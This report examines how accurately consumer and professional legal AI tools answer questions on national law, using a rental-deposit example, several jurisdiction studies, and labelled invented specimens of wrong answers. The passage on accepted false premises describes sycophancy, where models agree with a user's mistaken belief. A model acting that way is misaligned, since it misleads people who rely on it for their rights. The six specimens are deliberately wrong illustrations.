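# Legal AI for consumers and for professionals: accuracy on national law and the risk of confident error

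## What the tools are and what counts as a wrong answer

Legal AI is software that uses a large language model to answer questions about the law, find legal sources or draft legal documents. A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Lawyers use this software for research and drafting. People without a lawyer use it to learn their rights and obligations toward a landlord, an employer or a former spouse.

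Consumers and professionals mostly use different products, but in both cases a model can write a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. This problem is worse in law because a statement may be true in one jurisdiction (the country, state or other area whose law governs a problem) and false in another.

### The kinds of tool

A general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an assistant for any subject. Anyone can open an account, and the basic versions are free, with paid subscriptions for heavier use. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of model answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, gives three reasons people might use one for a legal problem: it costs little or nothing, it is easy to talk to, and it fits its reply to the person's situation. General chatbots aren't limited to one country's law. They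 will answer a question about a flat in Tasmania as readily as one about a flat in Los Angeles, even if their training text contained little Tasmanian law.

A consumer legal tool is a product that a company or charity offers to the public specifically for legal help. DoNotPay, an American subscription service that advertised itself as a "robot lawyer", is probably the best known. Such a product may be built on a collection of checked legal texts or on an ordinary model with added instructions, and buyers can't tell which from the word "legal" in the name.

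Professional platforms are sold to lawyers and connect a language model to a maintained legal database. The publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. LexisNexis introduced Lexis+ AI in October 2023. Thomson Reuters followed with Westlaw AI-Assisted Research that November and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for law librarians and lawyers, lists newer rivals such as Vincent AI, Alexi and Midpage.

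These are paid services, and the publishers don't aim them at a tenant with a single dispute. Even researchers have had trouble getting access. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, reports that Thomson Reuters sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not make it generally available for education and research. A platform's coverage depends on its database, so one with American cases and statutes has no special advantage on a tenancy in Sydney.

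### Where an answer comes from

A memory-only answer is one that a model gives from its training, without looking anything up. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the numbers inside the model when a prediction is wrong. The trained model is a very large set of numbers in which no one can look up a statute. When a user asks a question, the model works out which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is finished.

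Magesh and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a simple request for the year of a court decision. Brown v. Board of Education, the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, appears often in ordinary text, so a model has had many chances to learn the date. An obscure case may hardly appear at all, but the model follows the same procedure and may produce a plausible year, whether right or wrong.

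A model's training data also ends at a fixed date, so an answer drawn from memory can rely on law that has since changed. For forty years American courts followed the Chevron doctrine, deferring to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024. OpenAI's o3 model, whose training data ended in May 2024, later applied Chevron in a law school exam, an example that LLRX takes from the academic literature.

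In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model selected passages along with the user's question. The search either matches keywords or converts the question and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for the closest match. The model then uses the question and the passages to write its answer. Both the search and the writing can go wrong, and the model still composes its answer by predicting words.

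Web search is retrieval with the open web as the collection. It lets a general chatbot find a statute from last month, but it can also return blogs, landlords' newsletters and out-of-date government pages. Some chatbots search by default, but LLRX warns that a tool with search may not use it for every question. The same product may therefore give a user some answers based on search and others based only on the model's training.

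Editors choose what goes into a curated database and keep it up to date. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, draws on guides that Thomson Reuters says more than 650 lawyer-editors have created and curated. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research draws on cases, statutes and markers from KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. A citator shows whether a case or statute is still good law. Lawyers need one because an opinion's text doesn't change when a court overrules it. The Chevron opinion reads as it did in 1984, and only a separate record shows that the Supreme Court has overruled it.

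### How long may a landlord keep a deposit?

One scenario in *Place Matters* concerns a tenant who still hasn't received their deposit back 45 days after the lease ended. How long the landlord can keep the deposit is an ordinary legal question, but it can't be answered without knowing where the home is.

According to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the whole deposit, or to return what is left of it with an itemized statement of the deductions. Deductions above $125 need invoices or receipts. A landlord who has a good reason for not finishing repairs in that time can send a good-faith estimate of the cost, and then has 14 days after the work ends to send the receipts. A landlord who has sent nothing after 45 days is therefore late, and one who keeps the money in bad faith may have to pay up to twice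 the deposit in damages.

In England, the deadline for returning a deposit does not run from the day the tenant leaves. According to the British government's guide *Tenancy deposit protection*, the landlord must put the deposit into a government-approved scheme within 30 days of receiving it and return it within 10 days of both sides agreeing how much the tenant gets back. If they disagree, the money stays protected in the scheme until the dispute is resolved, so a landlord who has been silent for 45 days is in a different position from one who has spent that time arguing with the tenant over a stained carpet.

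In New South Wales the question contains a mistake, because the landlord is not supposed to hold the deposit, which is called a bond there. The *Residential Tenancies Act 2010* caps the bond at four weeks' rent. Section 162, quoted in the Tenants' Union of NSW's *Sample letter*, requires a landlord who receives a bond to deposit it with the state within 10 business days. NSW Fair Trading, a government agency, then holds the money. When the tenancy ends, the tenant can claim the bond online without waiting for the landlord, according to NSW Government's *Getting your bond back at the end of a tenancy*. The landlord then has 14 days to agree to the claim or apply to a tribunal to dispute it. If the landlord does nothing, Fair Trading pays the tenant, according to NSW Government's *Rental Bonds Online for self-managing landlords*.

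Deposit rules also vary within countries. Scotland and Northern Ireland have deposit schemes separate from the English and Welsh ones. In Tasmania, the owner must start a claim within three days of getting the keys back, according to CBOS Tasmania's *Claiming a rental bond*, so it isn't enough to know that a rental is in Australia. Cities can add their own procedures. A tenant in Berkeley, California, has the state's 21-day rule and also a local rent board with its own petition forms, which Berkeley Rent Board's *Suggestions recovering your security deposit* describes.

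The rules also change on fixed dates. On April 1, 2025, California began requiring landlords to photograph the home if they deduct repair or cleaning costs from a security deposit, as the San Francisco Rent Board's *Upcoming changes to Security Deposit laws* announced. On January 1, 2026, the state changed how landlords must return deposits. In England, the assured periodic tenancy replaced the assured shorthold tenancy on May 1, 2026.

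Old pages stay online after those dates. Bromsgrove District Council's *Guide to your deposit* explains the rules in terms of assured shorthold tenancies. A copy of California's deposit statute on the Santa Clara County Superior Court's website places the 21-day rule in a subdivision that no longer contains it. Both publishers are public bodies, which a careful person or a search component would trust.

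An answer can also be wrong because the user left out a relevant fact. Someone who rents a room in Sydney may be a tenant, a boarding-house resident or a lodger, depending on facts such as how many beds the house has and whether the owner lives there. Redfern Legal Centre's *Getting Your Bond Back*, a factsheet from June 2018, gives each a different way to recover a bond. A tenant claims it from Fair Trading, a boarding-house resident should get it from the landlord within 14 days, and a lodger, who isn't covered by either of the relevant Acts, may have to sue in the Local Court. Few people would think to mention the number of beds, so a chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess which category the user is in.

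### What a wrong answer looks like

The deposit question is enough to show the main types of error. The six specimen answers that follow are invented.

A tenant in London asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit and gets this reply: "Your landlord has 21 days from the day you moved out to return the deposit or send you an itemized list of deductions." This is correct in California, so the error is *wrong jurisdiction*. It harms the tenant, who now believes in a deadline that England doesn't have and may never hear of the free dispute service that the deposit schemes run.

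The next type is the *repealed rule*, which includes rules that a legislature has replaced. For example, in late 2026 a tool might tell a Californian who has always paid rent online, "Your landlord has 21 days and may mail you a check. You get an electronic transfer only if you both agree to one." The 21-day deadline for returning the deposit still applies, but the rest was correct only until AB 414 took effect, which the Apartment Association of Orange County's *AB 414 FAQ* dates to January 1, 2026. Under AB 414, a landlord who took the deposit or the rent electronically must return the deposit electronically, unless the landlord and tenant have agreed otherwise in writing.

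An example of an *invented provision* is "Under section 1950.5(t) of the California Civil Code, a landlord with fewer than five rental units has 45 days to return a deposit." Section 1950.5 does govern deposits on homes, but the amended text, as reproduced in *AB 414* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, ends at subdivision (r) and gives small landlords no extra time. This is the easiest of the six errors to catch, since the reader only has to check whether subdivision (t) exists.

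Some wrong answers cite a *real provision that does not support the claim*. Suppose someone renting a home gets the answer, "Your landlord has 30 days to return what is left of your deposit (California Civil Code, section 1950.7)." A reader who looks up the section will find the 30 days, and a working link makes the answer look checked. But the reader may miss the opening subdivision, which limits the section to non-residential property; section 1950.5 covers homes (FindLaw, 2026). Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication because they are subtler, and catching one means reading and understanding the source.

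An answer with a *missing exception* states a true rule but leaves out an exception that could change the result. For example, a tool might tell a tenant, "Your landlord had 21 days to send you the repair receipts. It is now day 30, so the deductions are unlawful." That may well be right, but it is wrong if the landlord sent a good-faith estimate on day 20 because the repairs could not reasonably be finished in time. A tenant who sues relying on this answer could lose because of that exception, which the courts' own guide explains in two sentences.

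The last type, the *accepted false premise*, occurs when an answer builds on a mistaken assumption in the question instead of correcting it. A tenant in Sydney asks how long the landlord can keep the bond and gets the reply, "Your landlord may keep your bond for up to 14 days after you move out." The question wrongly assumes that the landlord holds the bond, and the reply accepts this. The 14-day period is real, but it is the time a landlord has to respond to a claim. The tenant then waits for the landlord to pay when they should file a claim with Fair Trading. LLRX links such errors to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes or wants. People without legal training are more exposed to them because they are less likely to know that the premise is false.

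Real answers can be harder to classify. Curran and colleagues print a reply to the Los Angeles deposit question that gave the correct deadline of 21 days but cited section 1950.5(g)(1). The rule is in (h)(1). Subdivision (g) now deals with photographs, although the old Santa Clara copy has the deadline in (g)(1). A tenant who relied on this reply would get the deadline right and would be embarrassed only if they quoted the subdivision in a letter.

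### Confident errors, incomplete answers and refusals

A confident error is a wrong answer whose wording gives the reader no sign that it may be wrong. All six specimens are confident errors. If the fourth had read "I believe it is 30 days, but that may be the rule for commercial premises, so check section 1950.5", it would still have been wrong, but the reader would have had a reason to check it and known where to look. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes hardly serves this purpose, because it appears under right answers too.

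An incomplete answer is true but leaves out something the user needs. "In California, 21 days" is incomplete because it cites no law and offers no next step. The line between an incomplete answer and a missing exception is not sharp, but it is reasonable to draw it where the omission makes the answer false for the person asking, as when the answer describes deductions as unlawful even though the exception would allow them. In a refusal, the tool declines to answer, though it may suggest calling a tenants' advice service. A refusal can leave someone without help if they have nowhere else to turn, but it doesn't give them a false belief.

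Researchers define these categories differently, so "hallucination" can mean different things in different studies. Magesh and colleagues first classify a response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then classify correct responses as grounded (citing valid and relevant sources), misgrounded (citing sources that don't apply or don't support the response) or ungrounded (citing nothing for key claims). They count any incorrect or misgrounded response as a hallucination. Unusually, they call refusals and ungrounded responses "incomplete", while they count a partial answer as correct if what it contains is true.

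Curran and colleagues compare the model's summary of a law with the text at the exact place the model cites. They call a summary a minor hallucination if it is accurate in most but not all essential respects, and a major one if it is less accurate than that. Vendors have used less strict definitions. Magesh and colleagues report that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for made-up cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any plausible response that is completely false. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

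Whether the Los Angeles reply counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Curran and colleagues marked it a minor hallucination. Under the rules in *Hallucination-Free?*, it would probably be misgrounded and therefore a full hallucination. Under the narrowest of the vendors' definitions, it would not be a hallucination, because section 1950.5 exists.

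## Whether the same question gets a worse answer in some countries

The deposit question has a different answer in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but a model could in principle be equally accurate for all three. Curran and colleagues put the same 100 everyday problems to three models, once for each city, and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The models, from late 2024, are long out of date, so these figures don't show how often a current chatbot errs. The gap between the cities matters more here, and several studies from 2026 help to show where it comes from and whether it persists.

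### One hundred problems in three cities

Comparing how well a model knows two countries' law is hard because a lower score on one country's statutes or cases may only mean that those questions were harder. For example, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 264 disputes under Chinese law and 197 under US law. The American cases had about 13.5 recorded facts each and the Chinese ones about 10.9, so a model could do worse on the American set simply because there was more to find out. The same problem arises when comparing a score from a single-country test, such as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), with a score from an American one.

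Curran and colleagues addressed this with functionalism, a method from comparative law. They started with a practical problem, such as an unreturned deposit, and compared the solutions each place offers, whatever kind of statute contains them. Because the problem stays the same, a difference in error rates is some evidence that the model has learned one place's law better than another's.

The problems came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles. The researchers chose 25 problems each on housing, employment, and family, and 25 on crime and traffic combined. They rewrote each post as one or two neutral sentences followed by a question, and removed words that showed where it came from, such as "DMV", the American abbreviation for a vehicle licensing office. Rewording can't remove every trace of the forum, which is largely American. Its users mostly post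 about problems that arise under American law, and some of those may fit less neatly into English or Australian law.

Each prompt named the city and asked for an answer, the exact provision behind it and a summary of that provision. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because a model may word its answer differently each time, the researchers asked every question ten times and marked the most frequent response, which left 900 answers, 300 for each city. They also found that responses that kept recurring were wrong less often.

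Two of the authors, both lawyers who have practised, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. They used the labels of minor and major hallucination described earlier, plus "accurate" and "no law", which they gave when a model replied that no written law applied. Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the answers, and their agreement on those was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent for this kind of work, but it leaves a fair number of labels open to dispute.

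| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law | Any error | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% | 24% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% | 46% |

Los Angeles had 64 minor and 72 major errors out of 300, for an overall error rate of 45% and a major error rate of 24%. Minor errors were rarer in Sydney than in Los Angeles, so Sydney's higher overall rate comes entirely from major errors, which were almost twice as common there.

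The "no law" answers count toward the 300 but never as errors, even when a law did apply. Gemini gave 75 of the 86, which makes its error rates look lower. Excluding the "no law" answers raises the error rates to 50%, 61% and 68% and leaves the cities in the same order.

The order is less consistent for individual models. GPT-4o made major errors in 13% of its Los Angeles answers, 40% of its London answers and 38% of its Sydney answers, so its main gap was between Los Angeles and the other two cities. Major error rates differed significantly between cities for each of the three models. For errors of any size, the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only for Claude, though it was clear when the models' results were pooled.

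The lawyers marked the citation and the summary but did not directly mark the answer to the person's question, so the Sydney result does not mean that 61% of users there would have received wrong advice. A model can cite the wrong subsection and still give the right deadline, as one did for the Los Angeles deposit. The lawyers did check that the citation and summary matched, and found a mismatch or an answer that missed the question in only 22 of the 900 cases.

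The errors were also the kind a quick check would miss. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that doesn't exist. In nearly all the errors, the model named a real act or code but got the section number or the section's content wrong.

### Whether training data explains the gap

Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of places with fewer people because people have written less about it. They cite Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models make more mistakes about things that rarely appear in their training text. California has 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. More people should mean more law firm websites, blog posts and forum threads about the same few statutes, and so more chances for a model to learn them.

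The best support comes from within the Sydney results. Australia regulates most employment through a federal statute, the Fair Work Act 2009, while each state has its own tenancy law. The models cited the Fair Work Act 33 times and erred in 39% of those answers. They cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act 32 times, and none of those answers was fully accurate.

The error rates by topic fit the same pattern. Sydney's rate on employment was 41%, close to the 43% for Los Angeles, but on housing it was 79%, against 55% for Los Angeles and 61% for London. A model that was bad at Australian law in general would have done badly on employment too. Sydney's rate was also lower on family law, which is mostly federal in Australia, than on crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters (56% against 68%).

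This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The companies don't publish their training data, so Curran and colleagues couldn't count how often each act appears in it, and they say they did not try to establish a cause. The two acts also cover different topics. Housing had the highest error rate in all three cities, so models may have done badly on the tenancy act partly because housing law is hard for them anywhere.

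The way a place arranges its laws may also matter. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. For a custody question in Los Angeles, a model can safely start with the California Family Code, while for London it has to choose between the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 and several others before recalling a section. This could help explain London's result, which population can't explain because England has more people than California.

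*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) removes some of these doubts by comparing how models answer questions about two data protection laws. One is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which companies, lawyers and regulators have written a great deal about. The other is Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, first issued in 2021. Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and put them to three freely available models in both Arabic and English. The models could reply that no such article existed or that they weren't sure.

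When asked only which article governs a given matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR. For the Saudi law, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 40% of the time, Nemotron-3-Super 13% and GPT-OSS-120B 7%. Guessing should have been easier for the Saudi law, which has 43 articles to the GDPR's 99.

Asking in English rather than Arabic made little difference. Two models did somewhat better in English and one in Arabic, but the differences were within the margin of error. Switching to English therefore doesn't help a person in Riyadh, because the difficulty is Saudi law rather than the language of the question.

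The study is small. Because the free services had daily limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, and just 55 of those came from Gemini. The Saudi law is also newer than the GDPR and has had a major amendment, so the models may have seen too little text about it, or too much that was out of date. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to the small sample, and training data is the most plausible explanation. Neither study shows how much text about a law a model needs to answer accurately.

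### Newer models

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the gap may be closing. It describes situations that could occur anywhere and asks for the outcome under Chinese, Californian or German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

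GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 97% and 100% for China, California and Germany on multiple-choice questions that each named one jurisdiction. Smaller or weaker models scored lower, especially for Germany. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, scored 95% for China, 90% for California and 57% for Germany. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is much larger, scored 96%, 86% and 73%.

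The near-perfect scores deserve much less weight because of how Yang and colleagues built the test. Before any lawyer saw a question, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it. The researchers kept the question only if all three models gave the same answer and cited suitable sources. Otherwise, they discarded it or sent it back for rewriting. A question about German law that strong models get wrong would rarely have passed this filter. It is therefore unsurprising that closely related models did well on the remaining questions, and the test can't show whether they are as accurate on German law as on Californian law.

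Weaker models did poorly on German law questions that stronger models could handle. This matters for people who use free or built-in assistants, which often run on smaller models.

Even the strong models were much worse at naming their sources. On a score that combines how many of the right sources a model cites with how many of its citations are right, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 got about 60 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than the open questions a tenant would have to ask. China, California and Germany are all large places with a great deal of published law, so a newer test of somewhere like Tasmania would tell us more about the gap that Curran and colleagues found.

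### When the question names no country

People often don't say where they live when they ask a chatbot a question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests how models respond in that case. It mentions a magazine report about Canadian accountants correcting AI-written tax guidance that followed US rules.

The study's 60 prompts covered subjects such as taxes, unemployment insurance, patients' rights and complaints about public services, and none named a country. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each of the 2,520 responses, recorded which country's rules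 each response described.

When instructed to give a single answer, the models described US rules in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese prompts. Even the Chinese-developed models described US rules for 81% of the English prompts, compared with 70% for the American-developed models. Switching from English to Chinese made all seven models more likely to describe Chinese rules and less likely to describe US ones.

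The 74.5% figure comes from prompts that told the chatbot to state only its single best response, which few users do. Without that instruction, only about 24% of the responses to English prompts described US rules alone. Nearly half compared several countries, and another quarter kept to general principles. The instruction made little difference in Chinese, where about 51% of responses described Chinese rules without it. A Chinese speaker in Toronto may therefore be more likely to get the wrong country's law than an English speaker there, at least when neither mentions Canada.

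The prompts were bare noun phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", which read more like encyclopedia headings than questions. A real person would write "I was laid off last week, can I claim anything?", and might mention pounds, a province or the name of an agency. Those details could help the model identify the right country, or the personal wording could lead it to assume one too soon.

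Some of the Chinese phrases may also have indicated the country. The prompt about administrative appeals uses the term from the title of mainland China's Administrative Reconsideration Law, and the prompts are in simplified characters, which are used on the mainland but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that translation could account for part of the effect, as could training data, human feedback during training and hidden instructions from the companies.

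One person labelled all the responses. A second coder relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%, which is enough agreement to support a pattern this strong.

For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead collected 3,077 English queries that people had typed into chatbots, on subjects from protein to visas. Where a query gave no sign of a country, they counted the answers that relied on American institutions or rules without saying so. When one person asked whether government agencies hire trainee property appraisers, the answer listed the US tax authority and the Army Corps of Engineers.

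This happened in 3% to 14% of answers without web search and 8% to 21% with it, depending on the model and the type of question. Search lowered the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but roughly doubled it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A search that returned mostly American pages would raise the rate, though Ceron and colleagues did not establish the reason for the increase.

Only 247 of the queries were about law, and many of the others have the same answer everywhere, so the rate for legal questions alone is probably higher. The measure is also not very reliable. Another model marked the answers, and when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their agreement on this point had a kappa of only 0.28, which rose to 0.40 after discussion. Both studies accessed the commercial models through programming interfaces. A consumer app may know roughly where its user is, and could do better if it used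 that information.

### Not knowing the law, or using another place's

A model can give a Sydney tenant a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the New South Wales rule, or because it has applied California's instead. Naming New South Wales in the question may be enough to fix the answer if the model applied the wrong state's law. But if it never learned the local rule, naming the place may only make the error more convincing, since the answer may cite the right act and misstate its contents.

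In *Place Matters*, every prompt named the city, so a missing location can't explain the errors. But the lawyers recorded only that a summary was wrong, not whether it would have been right somewhere else, so some of the Sydney errors may have been correct statements of the law in Melbourne.

Alrajeh's results suggest that the models mostly didn't know the Saudi law well, rather than confusing it with the European one. The European law contains some rights that the Saudi law lacks, such as the right to take one's data to another company. When Alrajeh asked which Saudi article created such a right, the models had 15 chances to give the number of the matching European article and never did. The article numbers they invented stayed within the Saudi law's own numbering. On questions that did have an answer, 40% of the wrong citations fell within three articles of the right one, so the models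 seem to have remembered the right law vaguely.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models mix up the laws of different jurisdictions. They gave each model one set of facts and a pool of legal conclusions to match to China, California and Germany. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly in 87% of cases, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 did worse than Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, and its scores for each jurisdiction separately were only a few points above its score for all three together. This means that when it failed, it usually got all three wrong, which could reflect trouble with the task's format as much as confusion about the law.

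*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the two failures. Income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, differ by state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia (153 questions). Because the answers are numbers, Feng could compare each wrong answer with the limits in every other state.

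Both models answered from memory. They were right in 48% to 68% of responses about pregnant women and infants, but in 21% to 28% of those about parents. Feng asked each question twice and examined the errors that were repeated identically.

| What the repeated wrong number matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier limit in the same state | 22 | 16 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
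| A general federal threshold | 8 | 6 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| All repeated errors | 51 | 62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, gave New York's limit for infants when asked about New Mexico. But an answer that matches another state's current figure may instead be an old figure from the right state. When asked about parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41% of the federal poverty level, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng counted such cases as out of date rather than as mix-ups. If every match with another state had counted as a mix-up, the totals would have been 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT.

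Even the smaller totals may include some coincidences, since many states share the same limit. Feng also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and a chatbot that looked up the state's current figures might well do better. Still, these were recent models. A question needs to name the state, and every question here did, but both models sometimes gave another state's number.

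## Tests of what models know about one country's law

The answer to each of Feng's Medicaid questions was a single number, but most people with a legal problem need to know the rule, the provision it comes from and what it means for them. A model may get one of these right and another wrong. Tests on one country's law can show where models fail, because local lawyers can write several kinds of question about the same law and mark the answers.

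### American court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, an early large study, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The 14 tasks ranged from simple ones, such as naming the court that decided a case, to stating what the case held. For nine of them, existing databases supplied the right answer, and the researchers counted any other response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer. Across those nine tasks combined, the hallucination rate was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, with the other two models in between.

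A pooled rate like this depends heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4 always named the right court for Supreme Court cases, but the citation in the question already identified the court. It named the wrong court for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. It named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court opinions. It did no better than chance at saying whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed the decision under appeal.

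No database listed what each case held, so Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. GPT-4's own answers about the holding contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases. The true error rates must be at least that high, and may be higher because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

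The researchers also asked the models about dissents that the named judge had never written. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent were real in 69% of the Supreme Court questions and 84% of the appeals court ones. Llama 2 almost never did, though often only because it answered that a real case or judge did not exist.

All four models are obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current models, but it is less clear whether the problem has gone away. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a memory-only test built on 1,000 American court opinions, found that current models still struggled to recover exact case citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. In that study, GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

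### Choosing an answer and writing one in Colombia

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Rubén Manrique, Juan David Gutiérrez and colleagues, is a much broader test, with 1,042 questions across ten areas of law, including family, labor and tax law. Law students and the project's legal staff wrote the questions, and a legal assistant and three specialist evaluators reviewed them. The reviewers rejected 42 of the 1,084 questions submitted and edited 93% of those they kept. In most areas a single specialist did the expert review, so there is no measure of how often experts would disagree about the right answer.

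The test has 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 682 questions that ask for a short answer of up to 150 words, and 55 that describe a situation and require a full legal analysis. Fifteen models answered all of them in Spanish, from memory, with no web access or other tools.

| Model | Multiple choice (share correct) | Written answers (score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 0.447 |
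| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.451 |
| GLM 5.2 | 85.6% | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 0.352 |
| Command R | 57.7% | 0.329 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 90.5%, and Command R scored lowest, at 57.7%. Guessing would give about 25%. The models did best on labor, tax and civil law and worst on procedural and administrative law, which cover questions such as how to file a claim or challenge a government decision.

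Some of the lost marks were due to problems with the questions. Two of the ten hardest relied on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. Another concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These cases are too few to change the overall findings. Of the 305 questions, 95 were easy enough for every model.

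On the written questions, no model scored above 0.451. This score doesn't measure the share of written answers that were correct, so it doesn't show that the best models, which were right nine times out of ten when choosing an answer, were right less than half the time when writing one. Manrique and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they warn that even a model with a high multiple-choice score may get most of its written answers wrong.

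### What a score of 0.45 means

An expert prepared a reference answer for each written question. Two other models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, scored each reply against that answer, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Factual overlap makes up three quarters of each score and similarity of meaning makes up the other quarter.

To measure factual overlap, the marking model breaks both answers into separate statements. It counts the statements that match (*m*), those that appear only in the reply (*e*, for extra) and those that appear only in the reference (*o*, for omitted). The overlap is then

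F = 2*m* / (2*m* + *e* + *o*),

which is 1 if the two answers make the same statements and 0 if they share none. For similarity of meaning (*S*), software compares the two texts as lists of numbers, as some retrieval systems do. The final score is 0.75*F* + 0.25*S*.

One question in the benchmark asks whether Colombian law contains a rule on the right to petition the authorities. The reference answer has three points: yes, Article 23 of the constitution, and Law 1755 of 2015. Suppose a model answers yes and cites Article 23, then adds that anyone may use the right, that the authority must respond promptly, and that a court can order it to respond. Two statements match, three are extra and one is missing, so the overlap is 4 / (4 + 3 + 1), or 0.5. If the similarity is 0.6, the score is about 0.53. Everything in this hypothetical reply is true, and its only fault is that it omits the statute.

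A score of 0.45 can therefore belong to a true answer that is incomplete or says more than the reference, or to one that mixes right and wrong statements. It is even harder to tell from an average of 0.45 how many answers were right. The scores do show that very few answers came close to the expert's. Across all 15 models, 39% of the written answers scored below 0.3 and only 6% scored above 0.7.

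Human marking gives a better idea of how good the answers were. A lawyer, helped by two students who looked up every cited provision, marked 323 answers without knowing which model had written them. The average was 2.85 out of 5, and the team judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. GPT-5.4 marked the same answers, giving an average of 2.32 and judging only 8.8% useful. The human figures cover all 15 models, including weak and old ones such as Command R, so the best models presumably did better than 41.8%. A lawyer can still use a sound analysis that cites the wrong article, because they will notice the error, but a tenant may copy the wrong citation into a letter.

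Human and automatic marking ranked the models in nearly the same order. The order on multiple choice was also close to the order on written answers, so a multiple-choice test is an easy way to find the stronger models. But it is a poor guide to how well even the strongest will answer a person who asks about a dismissal or a divorce without supplying options, because in the test the model only has to pick the right answer from four.

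Most legal benchmarks rely too heavily on closed questions, and test designers have started to address this. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, includes 117 essay questions from bar exams for this reason.

### Wrong articles from real laws

The most worrying Colombian results concern citations. On a subset of 350 written questions, the models made 5,140 citations to numbered laws, articles or other legal rules. GPT-5.4 graded them, classing 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Curran and colleagues had similarly found that nearly all the errors in Los Angeles, London and Sydney involved real laws.

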